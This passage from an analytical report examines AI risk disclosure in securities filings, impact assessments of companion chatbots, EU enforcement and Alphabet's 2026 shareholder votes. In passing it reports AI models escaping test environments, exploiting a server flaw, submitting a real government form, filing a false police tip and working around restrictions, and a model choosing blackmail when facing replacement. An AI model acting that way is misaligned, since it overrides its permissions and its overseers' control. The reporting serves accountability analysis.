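Investors usually lack a denominator for incident counts, and the 481 million transcripts probably don't provide a useful one. Four incidents in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts presumably came from tests in which the model had no open connection and no reason to attack anything. The rate among tests in which such an incident could happen would therefore be far higher.

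Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company searched its recent tests of unreleased models for cases where a model had escaped its closed environment. The false tip was a different kind of event, because Haiku 4.5 had been on the market since the previous autumn and was on the police website because its task had sent it to real web pages. A reader of the August account could reasonably have thought that Anthropic had looked for the worst problems, but would have had no way of knowing that a released model had contacted the police.

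The October report was by far the most informative of the documents. Besides the false tip, Anthropic described how Claude Mythos Preview had exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation after the public tool failed. An unreleased model submitted a real government form because either its practice copy had not loaded or the model had closed it. Mythos 5 used access tokens to reach public data that normally costs money. Anthropic called most of this "persistence". *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) quotes the company's definition of the term, which is working around a restriction instead of stopping.

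Anthropic did not name most of the affected organisations, at their request and to protect their systems. Some details became public through the press instead. UA.News' *Claude подав хибну наводку поліції Філадельфії про вбивство* cites a New York Times report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's agents had sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form. The department did not process them.

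Investors could have read about the tip before the prospectus appeared. The four break-ins in the filing also match the incidents in Anthropic's September report, although NDTV describes them as previously undisclosed. The prospectus gave these disclosures legal weight but added little new information. It covers the worst incidents, while the October report gives a better idea of the everyday ones.

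The tip alone was hardly material. No one was hurt, and it probably embarrassed Anthropic more than it hurt the company financially. The 72-day delay is more significant, because a company that sells agents to banks and hospitals needs to notice quickly when an agent does something wrong. An investor could reasonably ask for the typical delay across all such incidents. Anthropic considered the problem serious enough to suspend internet access for all its internal evaluations.

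### Presenting a past event as a possibility

A risk factor can be misleading even if every word in it is true. In the leading example, Google discovered in March 2018 that a software flaw in Google+, its social network at the time, had exposed private profile data for about three years, affecting up to 500,000 users. Google fixed the flaw and decided not to tell the public. An internal memo had warned that disclosure would attract regulators, when Facebook was already in trouble over the misuse of its users' data. In its quarterly filings that April and July, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors, which described privacy failures as something that could happen, had not materially changed.

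The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw in October 2018, Alphabet's shares fell, and investors led by Rhode Island sued. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court revived most of it in 2021. It held that warning of a risk that "could" or "may" arise can mislead a reasonable investor when the risk has already happened. Google had fixed the flaw by then, but the court held that this did not matter. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle, without admitting wrongdoing.

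Other courts have been more lenient. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit, in a case about food safety at the restaurant company Yum! Brands, reasoned that risk factors concern the future and ordinarily don't describe a company's present condition. The Supreme Court took up the issue in a case against Facebook but dismissed the appeal in November 2024 without deciding it. Anthropic and Alphabet are both headquartered in California, where the Ninth Circuit's stricter view applies.

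Two press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus show how much wording can matter. Both cover a passage on models that try to avoid being shut down, including by "behavior resembling blackmail". NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* describes this as something some models have already done, while IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* describes it as a concern about advanced future systems.

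The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic's model chose blackmail in 84% of runs of one test scenario. A year later, Anthropic said it had fully removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

A lawsuit modelled on the Google+ case would probably fail. Google hid a leak of real people's data, whereas Anthropic had already published its test, which used a fictional scenario, so the information was part of the "total mix" available to investors. But an investor who first learned of the behaviour from the prospectus, and read the passage as IBTimes UK did, would not realise that the behaviour had appeared in an earlier test. One more sentence giving the test's date and circumstances would prevent this misunderstanding.

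Alphabet will face a similar choice in its next annual report. If it warns only that its models "could" gain access to other firms' systems, and does not mention the three companies that Gemini models reportedly hacked, it will repeat the wording that cost it $350 million.

### Enforcement over exaggerated claims

The SEC has punished companies for false statements about AI, but its best-known cases involve exaggerated capabilities rather than understated risks. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 in penalties for misrepresenting how they used AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants, had misled investors about how much the system relied on human workers. That April the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping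 app Nate, of raising over $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when contract workers did much of the work.

These cases were fairly easy to prove, since an investigator can check whether call-centre workers are typing in the orders. Courts often treat vague claims, such as "our safeguards are robust", as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. Specific claims are riskier for the company. If a developer told investors that its filters block 99% of attacks when its own tests showed 80%, the case would look much like the one against Presto. Companies therefore have a reason to keep such numbers out of their filings.

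### AI risk factors across the stock market

The Conference Board, a business research group, found in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that 72% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The most common concern was reputation, which 38% of companies mentioned, followed by cybersecurity at 20%.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) covered more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies, not just the largest. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the passages were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

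AI risk warnings became six times as common among S&P 500 companies in two years, but the risk itself is very unlikely to have grown that much. Companies adopted AI quickly in that time, but their lawyers also read one another's filings and don't want a client to be the only company that fails to mention AI. Once nearly every company includes a warning, its presence no longer helps investors choose between them. Details might help, such as which products use AI, what has gone wrong and what it cost.

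### A proposal for AI disclosure rules

In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to represent investors, recommended that the SEC require companies to define what they mean by artificial intelligence, disclose how the board oversees its use, if it does, and report separately the material effects of AI on their internal operations and on consumers. The committee was worried that companies' disclosures were inconsistent. One company may call a spreadsheet formula AI while another uses the term only for a chatbot, so their statements can't be compared.

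Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, replied that existing rules require companies to disclose AI's material effects on their results, business and risks, and that the SEC should not write new requirements for every new thing that affects business.

Anthropic's prospectus gives him some support, since it disclosed 93 pages of risks even though no rule mentions AI. But Anthropic was selling shares for the first time, under the strictest liability in securities law, and AI is its whole business. Alphabet satisfied the same principles with a few general sentences. A definition of AI and an account of board oversight would make such companies easier to compare, at little cost. Shareholders still would not learn how many people had received dangerous answers, because the committee did not ask for incident counts or failure rates. Even its section on consumers would have covered only what the company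 judged material.

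## What an impact assessment of a generative AI product would add

An impact assessment is a structured study of how a product affects particular groups of people, how severely it affects them, and what would reduce the harm. Model cards cover models and securities filings the company's finances, so neither has to describe the effects on the people harmed. An impact assessment starts with those people, and a good one would include several of the figures that investors lack. Regulators in Europe and the United States have been asking AI companies for such assessments since 2024, though some that the European Commission has read were bad.

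### Four kinds of assessment

A human rights impact assessment follows the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, a company should find out how its business affects people's rights, act on the findings, track whether the action worked and tell the public. The principles are not legally binding, but they cover every internationally recognised right, including the rights to privacy and life, so an assessor cannot justify leaving out a harm because another law deals with it.

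The other three kinds are compulsory in the EU for certain organisations. They differ in who has to carry them out, and most would miss a companion chatbot, meaning a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character:

| Assessment | Who has to do it | Who sees it | Would it cover a companion chatbot for teenagers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights impact assessment (UN Guiding Principles) | Nobody by law | Whoever the company chooses | Yes, if the company decides to do one |
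| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | Organisations whose use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk | The company; the regulator if a high risk remains | Very probably, but mainly its handling of data |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms using AI to score credit or price life and health insurance | The company; the regulator receives the results | Generally not |
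| Systemic risk assessment (Digital Services Act, Article 34) | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | The European Commission; later the public, with redactions | Only as part of a very large service |

Article 27 applies to deployers. A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan would have to describe how and how often it uses the system, which groups the system may affect, how it could harm them, how staff supervise it and what happens when it goes wrong. The assessment would cover loan refusals that developers' bias tests can't detect.

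The Digital Services Act (DSA) matters most for consumer products. Article 34 requires the largest services to assess four groups of risk every year: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and security; and harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. An outside auditor checks their compliance every year, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

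A company must also assess a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. The company is the first to judge whether it is, so if it decides that a chatbot is a minor addition, there may be no assessment to read until something goes wrong.

### What "targeted" means

Shareholders who ask for an assessment often ask for a "targeted" one, which covers one product, one use or one group of people. A company-wide study of Alphabet would have to cover search, advertising, cloud computing and self-driving cars, and would probably conclude only that AI has benefits and risks. A study of how the Gemini app affects users under 18 can reach a conclusion specific enough to act on.

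The company could choose an easy subject to assess. A thorough assessment of a chatbot's effect on homework, for example, could still omit every issue that has led to a lawsuit.

### Assessing a companion chatbot step by step

Suppose a company's companion chatbot has 2 million users aged 13 to 17, who each have 30 conversations a month. These figures and the failure rates below are invented.

The model card would describe the underlying language model. It might include tests for under-18s like those OpenAI ran on Astra, and report that the new model does better than the old one on self-harm tests. If the company licensed the model from another developer, that developer may never have heard of the companion.

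The assessors would first decide what to include in the study. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, a questionnaire sent to seven chatbot makers in September 2025, is a good guide. It covers free and paid versions, user-created characters, the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and messages sent to bring users back. A test of the model alone would not detect those messages, such as a midnight notification telling a 14-year-old that the chatbot character she treats as a boyfriend misses her.

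Next, the assessors would list who could be affected. The FTC distinguishes between children under 13, teenagers, young adults up to 24, and everyone older. Children under 13 belong on the list even if the product's rules forbid them to join, because some will join anyway. The list should also include people who never use the product, such as a student whose classmate uploads a photograph of them.

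The Guiding Principles call for meaningful consultation with those people, which for this product means talking to teenagers, parents, clinicians and families who blame a chatbot for a death. Teenagers are unlikely to describe a sexual conversation with a chatbot while a parent is listening, so the interviews need care. The assessors should also talk to the company's staff. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), by one of the three FTC commissioners who voted for the orders, cites reports that employees might have warned their companies that they were doing too little to protect young users.

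The assessors would then judge severity by three things: how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches, and whether anyone can put it right. (The principles call these scale, scope and irremediable character.) Likelihood comes after that. Suppose that one conversation in 100 contains a wrong homework answer, and that in one in a million the chatbot encourages self-harm:

2,000,000 users × 30 = 60,000,000 conversations a month

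60,000,000 × 1/100 = 600,000 wrong homework answers a month

60,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 60 conversations a month that encourage self-harm

Wrong homework answers are 10,000 times as common as the 60 conversations. Under the Guiding Principles, the conversations still take priority because death is irreversible, whereas a teacher can correct a wrong answer.

To estimate a rate as low as one in a million, the company needs software to flag suspicious conversations and people to check samples of both the flagged and unflagged conversations.

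Mitigation also needs real figures. Suppose that parental controls prevent 80% of the self-harm cases in families that switch them on, and that 10% of families do:

60 × 10% × 80% ≈ 5 cases prevented, leaving 55 a month

The company could truthfully advertise that its controls work 80% of the time, although 92% of the harm would remain. Software that detects and stops such conversations might catch 90% of them, leaving six a month, but it would also cut off some lonely teenagers who were in no danger. An age limit would exclude only teenagers who give their real age.

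The assessment should also record who accepted the residual risk. The FTC asks for the job title of the person who approved each version's release. Under the GDPR, a company that cannot reduce a high risk must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

The company could then publish the estimated rates, the groups it consulted and the controls it chose, without releasing anyone's conversations or explaining how to get round a filter. As follow-up, it would repeat the measurement after launch and after each major change. If it expected six cases a month and counted 40, shareholders would have reason to ask whether the software or the estimate was wrong.

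### Figures that only the company holds

An outsider can do parts of this work. Common Sense Media, for example, used test accounts to see whether ChatGPT alerted parents. But outsiders can't count the users or read a random sample of their conversations. The FTC's questions show how much a company could know about its product that its model card would leave out:

| Question | Model card | Impact assessment | Figures only the company holds |
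|---|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong? | Unsafe answers in prepared tests | Effects of characters, memory and reminders over months of use | Complaints by topic and age group; employees' warnings |
| How often, and to how many people? | Usually a comparison with an older model | Cases per month among teenagers | Users by age group; length of use; share of sexual replies to minors |
| At what cost? | Not covered | How grave the harm is, and whether people recover | Revenue by age group |
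| Do the controls work, and who answers for them? | Refusal and jailbreak scores | Harm before and after each control | Take-up of parental controls; measures the company rejected, and why |

The FTC asks for the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of daily use, which are more informative than an average. If the 95th percentile for the 2 million teenagers were four hours, 100,000 of them would spend at least four hours a day with the chatbot, though the average could still be low.

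Revenue by age group would help answer the investor's side of the third question. A company that gets 2% of its revenue from teenagers can afford to exclude them, but if the share is 30%, shareholders should expect management to look hard for reasons not to.

The seven recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, according to the FTC. The FTC's definition of a companion covers any generative AI program that can imitate human communication, for instance by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment, so it includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its definition of an assessment includes any measurement of how common or severe a bad effect is, so a company may have plenty of material that qualifies even if it has never commissioned an "impact assessment".

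The FTC ordered the companies to answer within 45 days for a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, and an official of each company had to swear to the answers. Shareholders will not see most of the answers because the FTC reports confidential commercial information only in combined or anonymous form. The subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI that the FTC confirmed in October 2026 are part of a separate investigation.

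### What the harm has cost so far

Lawsuits give some idea of the consequences. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. She alleged that a character on Character.AI had encouraged him and that the service did not intervene when he expressed suicidal thoughts. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that free speech law protects a chatbot's output. According to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*, the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and similar ones in Texas, Colorado and New York, and promised new safety features for users under 18.

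Google was a defendant in the settled case over a chatbot that another company ran, so an Alphabet shareholder who had read every Gemini model card would have found nothing about this risk. The settlement does not prove that the chatbot caused the death, and because the parties did not announce a sum, it does not show what such a case is worth.

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Futurism reported that the company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. The lawsuits may not have been the main cause, but they can't have helped a company whose appeal depended so much on young users.

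OpenAI is far larger and faces more plaintiffs. Florida sued it in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". An impact assessment that compared failure rates before and after those protections were introduced would be good evidence for either the states or OpenAI, depending on the results.

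Six days after the judge's order on the settlement, a lawyer at the firm that represented Garcia asked the FTC for its internal records on chatbots and children, including staff assessments of the risk. Law Street Media reads the request as groundwork for future cases, because plaintiffs who claim negligence need to show that a company could have foreseen the harm. A written assessment that predicts 60 dangerous conversations a month would show that. Company lawyers may therefore prefer not to have one, although a company will also find it hard to explain to a jury why it never looked for the danger.

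### Europe's questions about generative AI

In March 2024 the European Commission sent questions about generative AI to Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. The Decoder reported that the Commission asked about false answers, the viral spread of deepfakes and automated manipulation of voters, and requested internal documents on risk assessments. The companies had until 5 April to answer the questions on elections and until 26 April to answer the rest, according to Out-Law's *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny*.

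The Commission went back to two of them that May. It sent Microsoft a binding request about two generative AI features in Bing and warned that a late or misleading answer could cost the company up to 1% of its yearly turnover. It also asked X for more detail on its risk assessments of generative AI tools, as part of an investigation opened in December 2023.

So X knew by the spring of 2024 that the Commission thought generative AI should be assessed. It has since built xAI's chatbot Grok into its service. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined X's three yearly reports under the act and found that none assessed Grok or even mentioned it as a possible risk.

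On 31 December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites estimates that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. X restricted the feature on 8 January.

The Commission opened a case on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks and whether it had submitted the special report that the Digital Services Act requires before a feature with critical impact goes live (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still open on 3 December 2026.

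Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a "related system", which the act also covers. X might argue that Grok is a separate product from a separate company, but I find her argument persuasive for the version that replied to users on X and posted the pictures there, because it would be strange for the law to require X to assess how it recommends a picture but not how it makes one.

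Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened its own investigation in January. By October it was deciding whether X had met its duties on illegal content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. The EU also banned "nudifier" tools, effective December 2026. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that, as the ban began, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they protect users from such tools. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced the existing one.

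The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first chatbot with that status. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing the effects on minors and on users' mental well-being, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

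How much an impact assessment would add depends largely on which parts of ChatGPT OpenAI has to include. Most people use ChatGPT to chat, often without web search, and a teenager who treats it as a friend has little reason to search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system, but the Commission has not decided. If OpenAI assessed only search, it could comply and still leave out the conversations behind most of the lawsuits.

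The public will also have to wait. The first platforms under the act made their assessments in August 2023 but published them 15 months later, in November 2024, because publication follows the audit. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's assessment would appear around April 2028, by which time OpenAI will presumably have replaced every model it covers. Approved independent researchers may learn something sooner, because they can request internal data to study systemic risks. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

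### How good the assessments are

Companies seldom publish an assessment of a single generative AI product, so most of the evidence on quality comes from social media and online shops, and that evidence is not encouraging.

Meta commissioned a law firm to study how its platforms affected human rights in India, where critics had accused it of letting hatred of Muslims spread. In July 2022 it published a summary a few pages long and withheld the full report. The assessors had not examined the accusation that Meta moderated content with a political bias, one of the main complaints. Human rights groups were right to object, because readers of the summary could see that a study had taken place but could not check its findings or tell how much Meta had left out.

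The Commission can read the full assessment, and in May 2026 it fined the Chinese online shop Temu €200 million for a poor one. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. It had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods, and it had not properly considered how its recommendations and payments to influencers could spread such goods.

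To check the second point, the Commission had an independent organisation buy goods on Temu rather than relying on the company's word. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. An equivalent test of a companion chatbot would use testers who pose as teenagers.

Temu's fine was the largest under the Digital Services Act at the time, according to *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026). AliExpress was fined €550 million in July. In *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin concludes that an assessment must rest on evidence, concern the particular platform and address its design. A developer that wrote about "the risks of generative AI" in general would fail on the same grounds.

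The Commission has made similar criticisms of Meta and TikTok in preliminary findings, which both companies can contest. It called Meta's assessment of the risk to children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not given enough weight to outside evidence on how many such children use its services. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, concludes that platforms can no longer rely on opaque internal judgements.

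The TikTok finding, from November 2026, is the most relevant to the companion chatbot. The more a user watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok shows. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports the Commission's preliminary view that TikTok did not adequately assess how this affects users' mental health. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but its software gives more weight to how long people watch. A companion chatbot that learned from the length of conversations could similarly become gloomier with a gloomy teenager, because gloom keeps the teenager talking.

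Vergnolle found a different weakness in X's reports, whose sections on protecting minors dealt mostly with age checks and access to the platform. One report acknowledged that child abuse material was a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item". She also cites a press report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. With an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year, that is about 28 million users per member, even with three people. An assessor who had asked who runs the controls would have found it hard to rate the risk as low.

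All this evidence overrepresents failures, because the Commission announces fines and investigations but doesn't issue a press release when a report is good. Some assessments may be excellent, but investors cannot assume that a company they invest in has produced one.

### Formality or brake on a launch

Critics say companies write assessments to satisfy a rule and then launch what they had already planned. X's reports and Temu's report fit that description. The Commission's vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, felt the need to say that risk assessments "are not box‐ticking exercises", which suggests that she had read some written only to comply.

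An assessment, or the lack of one, has also led companies to change products. In 2019 Google hired the consultancy BSR to assess a tool that recognises celebrities in video. Google then offered the tool only to approved customers and limited it to recognising a defined list of famous people, who could ask to be removed. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users with vouchers for watching videos, in France and Spain. The DSA required TikTok to assess the risk of addiction before the launch, but it had not done so. The Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days and that August made a binding promise not to bring them back.

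Google had not yet released its tool widely, so it could still change the design easily. TikTok had launched, but it faced a regulator ready to act within days. X had neither of these reasons to hold back. It put Grok into a service with a very large audience, and the Commission opened its case 18 days after X itself had restricted the feature.

A shareholder who receives an assessment can therefore check its date against the launch date and look for something the company changed, delayed or cancelled because of it. The shareholder could also ask the FTC's question about rejected measures. A company has probably thought about the problem if it considered five safeguards for teenagers, adopted three and explained why it rejected the other two. If it can't name any safeguard it rejected, it may have written the assessment after making the decision.

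## Whether existing reports are enough: investors, boards and votes

Companies seldom publish an impact assessment of a generative AI product unless a regulator makes them, so some shareholders have put proposals asking for one to a vote. Boards often answer that model cards, transparency reports and other documents already cover the subject. Alphabet's annual meeting on 5 June 2026 is a good case for testing that answer, because both the board and the investors put their arguments in writing.

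Alphabet's board opposed all ten shareholder proposals on the 2026 ballot, and all ten failed. Three dealt with how Alphabet governs AI, and their full text is in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The votes below come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the results that the company filed with the SEC.

| Proposal | Filed by | Request | Support, all votes | Support, one-vote shares (estimate) |
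|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | SHARE, for the United Church of Canada's pension plan | Write oversight of AI into the audit committee's charter | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| 13 | Vancity Investment Management | An outside assessment of what more Alphabet could do about false information | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| 14 | National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) | A yearly report on the risks of using data improperly in AI | 12.21% | 37.6% |

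### Insider control of the vote

The last two columns differ so much because Alphabet has three classes of share. Class A shares carry one vote each and class C shares none. Class B shares carry ten, and insiders hold almost all of them. In April 2026 there were 5.82 billion class A shares and 0.836 billion class B shares:

5.82 billion × 1 vote = 5.82 billion votes

0.836 billion × 10 votes = 8.36 billion votes

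5.82 ÷ (5.82 + 8.36) ≈ 41%

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have 52.7% of the votes, so they can defeat any proposal by themselves. Holders of one-vote shares have about 41% and cannot pass anything that the insiders oppose.

Suppose that every share had voted on Proposal 13 and every ten-vote share had opposed it. Support of 9.3% overall would then mean:

9.3% ÷ 41% ≈ 23% of the one-vote holders' votes

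Holders of nearly a third of the one-vote shares did not vote on the proposal. About 4.01 billion votes were cast, of which 1.146 billion (28.6%) were in favour. *Google's AI Misinformation Risk*, by Open MIC, a campaign group that supported the proposal, puts the figure at 28.9%. Open MIC seems to have left out abstentions, which Alphabet counts as votes against. All these figures are estimates, because Alphabet does not publish results by class of share.

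Open MIC argues that a vote above 20% generally shows substantial concern, and that many boards treat it as a reason to talk to investors. That may be true, but about 70% of the outside votes did not support Proposal 13, and it would have failed even if every share had carried one vote.

A proposal to give every share one vote won 31.1% of the overall vote and an estimated 96% of the votes from shares that carry one vote each. Nearly all the outside shareholders who voted want equal votes, but they can't get them without the founders' consent. Anthropic also plans to leave its founders in control when it goes public, so its outside shareholders may be in a similar position.

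### Whether the documents cover false answers

The board called the assessment in Proposal 13 unnecessary and said it "would not offer additional benefit to our shareholders". This conclusion depends on three premises: that the existing documents cover the risk of AI-generated misinformation, that they are reliable, and that a further report would cost money without adding information. (The board did not mention the cost, but without one there would be little reason to refuse.)

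To support the first premise, the board cited Google's AI principles, its content policies, the training methods that make answers more factual, and the filters that block forbidden answers. It also cited the FACTS Leaderboard, a set of tests for factual accuracy published in November 2025, and the 350 red-team exercises in the February progress report. Finally, it pointed to model cards, Google's risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act, and a report under a European code on disinformation.

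These documents cover what can go wrong and what Google does about it, but they give much less information about how often it goes wrong. The board's statement gives no score from the FACTS tests, and a model's score would not be an error rate for AI Overviews anyway. The board concedes only that language models "occasionally produce incorrect or inaccurate outputs".

Some of the items concern a different problem. SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, helps people recognise a picture or video as AI-generated. That is useful against a fake video of a politician, but it doesn't help someone who reads a false medical claim in an AI Overview, because the reader already knows that AI wrote it.

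The European risk assessment is the board's best evidence, because the law specifies what it must cover and an outside auditor checks compliance. But it covers only the EU, and the public sees it after a delay and with redactions. When the board wrote its statement in April 2026, the Commission had not designated any chatbot under the act, so Google had no clear duty to assess the Gemini app separately.

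### Whether the documents are reliable

To support the second premise, the board says that Google works with independent evaluators, and names Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Outside testing is better than none, but Apollo is known for testing whether models deceive their users or developers, which has little to do with whether a search summary gets a company's history right. The board does not claim that anyone has given an independent opinion on the model cards or the progress report as a whole.

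Near the front of the proxy statement, Alphabet also states that the websites and materials it refers to are not part of the proxy statement or of any other document it files with the SEC. Most large companies use similar legal wording. Here, it means the board is asking shareholders to rely on model cards and a progress report whose contents are not part of the filing.

Zevin Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026) supports Proposal 11, which asked for a report on how Alphabet controls customers' data, particularly when governments use its cloud services. Alphabet had replied that its principles, policies and layers of oversight were sufficient. Zevin answered that these describe the safeguards Alphabet intends to have, and that investors lack evidence that it can enforce them. Similarly, a policy against harmful false answers shows that Google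 wants to prevent them, but investors would need a count of false answers before and after a change to see how well it succeeds.

### Whether an assessment would add anything

The third premise is the weakest. Vancity asked what additional actions Alphabet could take. The documents on the board's list describe what Google already does, so they would not answer the question even if they were complete and accurate.

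The board could have made a better case by criticising the request itself. The request concerns false information on "the platform", without specifying whether that means Search, YouTube, the Gemini app or all of them, and it does not ask for an error rate. Shareholders would receive only a summary, and they might learn little from it beyond recommendations for more training and better filters. A request for the monthly rate of serious errors in AI Overviews, checked by an outsider, would have been narrower and harder to call unnecessary.

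Expense is not a convincing objection for a company of this size. Alphabet earned $132.2 billion in 2025. If an assessment cost $5 million (an invented figure), it would take:

$5 million ÷ $132,200 million ≈ 0.004% of a year's profit

The legal cost could be much larger, because plaintiffs could use the assessment against Google. This is a legitimate reason for a board to hesitate, but Google's board did not cite it.

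### The investors' evidence

Vancity's own evidence also needs checking. Its proposal cites NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news, for its most striking figure, that Gemini "spreads false claims" nearly 17% of the time. Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation* (2026) attributes the same figure to Google's search overviews, which are a different product.

The proposal also leaves out how Gemini compares with other models. According to the title of the NewsGuard release it cites, AI models spread falsehoods in the news 35% of the time, so Gemini's rate was about half the overall rate. The proposal also cites NewsGuard's finding that Google's image generator advanced false claims "100 percent of the time when prompted to do so". This is useful evidence that the generator failed to refuse those requests, but it doesn't show how many people make them.

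The lawsuits are better evidence. Vancity listed cases in Delaware, Washington DC, Minnesota and Brazil over falsehoods from Google's AI. It also mentioned that Google removed its Gemma model from one of its platforms in October 2025 after a US senator said the model had generated false and serious criminal allegations about her.

Around the time of the vote, a court in Munich issued a temporary injunction over AI Overviews that had linked two local publishers to scams. According to Open MIC, the court found that Google's AI had confused the publishers with other companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements rather than search results. The ruling was not final. If other courts follow it, Google will have less protection than a search engine that points to what others have written, and each false answer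 could cost it more.

Google responded that "the overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews are accurate. That description would fit an error rate of one in ten or one in 10,000, an enormous difference at the scale of AI Overviews. Vancity had no error rate for AI Overviews. The board could have asked management for one, but it did not publish one.

### Oversight by the board

Proposal 12 was about who is responsible for the controls. Alphabet added oversight of civil and human rights to a committee charter in 2020 and removed it in October 2025, when it reorganised its committees. SHARE, the Canadian investor group, wanted the audit committee's charter to cover AI and its effects on human rights.

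The board replied that all directors discuss AI strategy regularly, that three committees cover parts of it, and that broad charters let them stay "nimble and flexible". It also cited the progress report and model cards as evidence of transparency.

SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) argues that existing reports "address operational transparency", not board oversight. SHARE is right, because a model card can describe a failed test in detail without showing whether any director heard of it or what would have happened if one had.

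It is less clear whether the change to the charter would have helped. SHARE cites a Glass Lewis survey in which 63% of companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American firms, had given AI oversight to a specific committee. Almost half of the American investors surveyed thought a charter or similar document should record that responsibility. But a charter shows only that directors have a duty, not how well they carry it out.

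At Alphabet the practical difference might also have been small. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* lists the same three directors, with the same chairman, on the audit committee and the new risk and compliance committee. The new committee started in October 2025 and met once that year. A shareholder would learn more from a short account of which AI incidents reached the directors, how soon, and whether the directors stopped or delayed anything. Zevin asked for something similar when it complained that Alphabet does not disclose what triggers a board review.

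The low vote for Proposal 12 is therefore not surprising. Alphabet had just created a committee for legal and operational risks, so an investor could want clear responsibility for AI and still doubt that it belonged with the audit committee.

### Data, censorship and conservative shareholders

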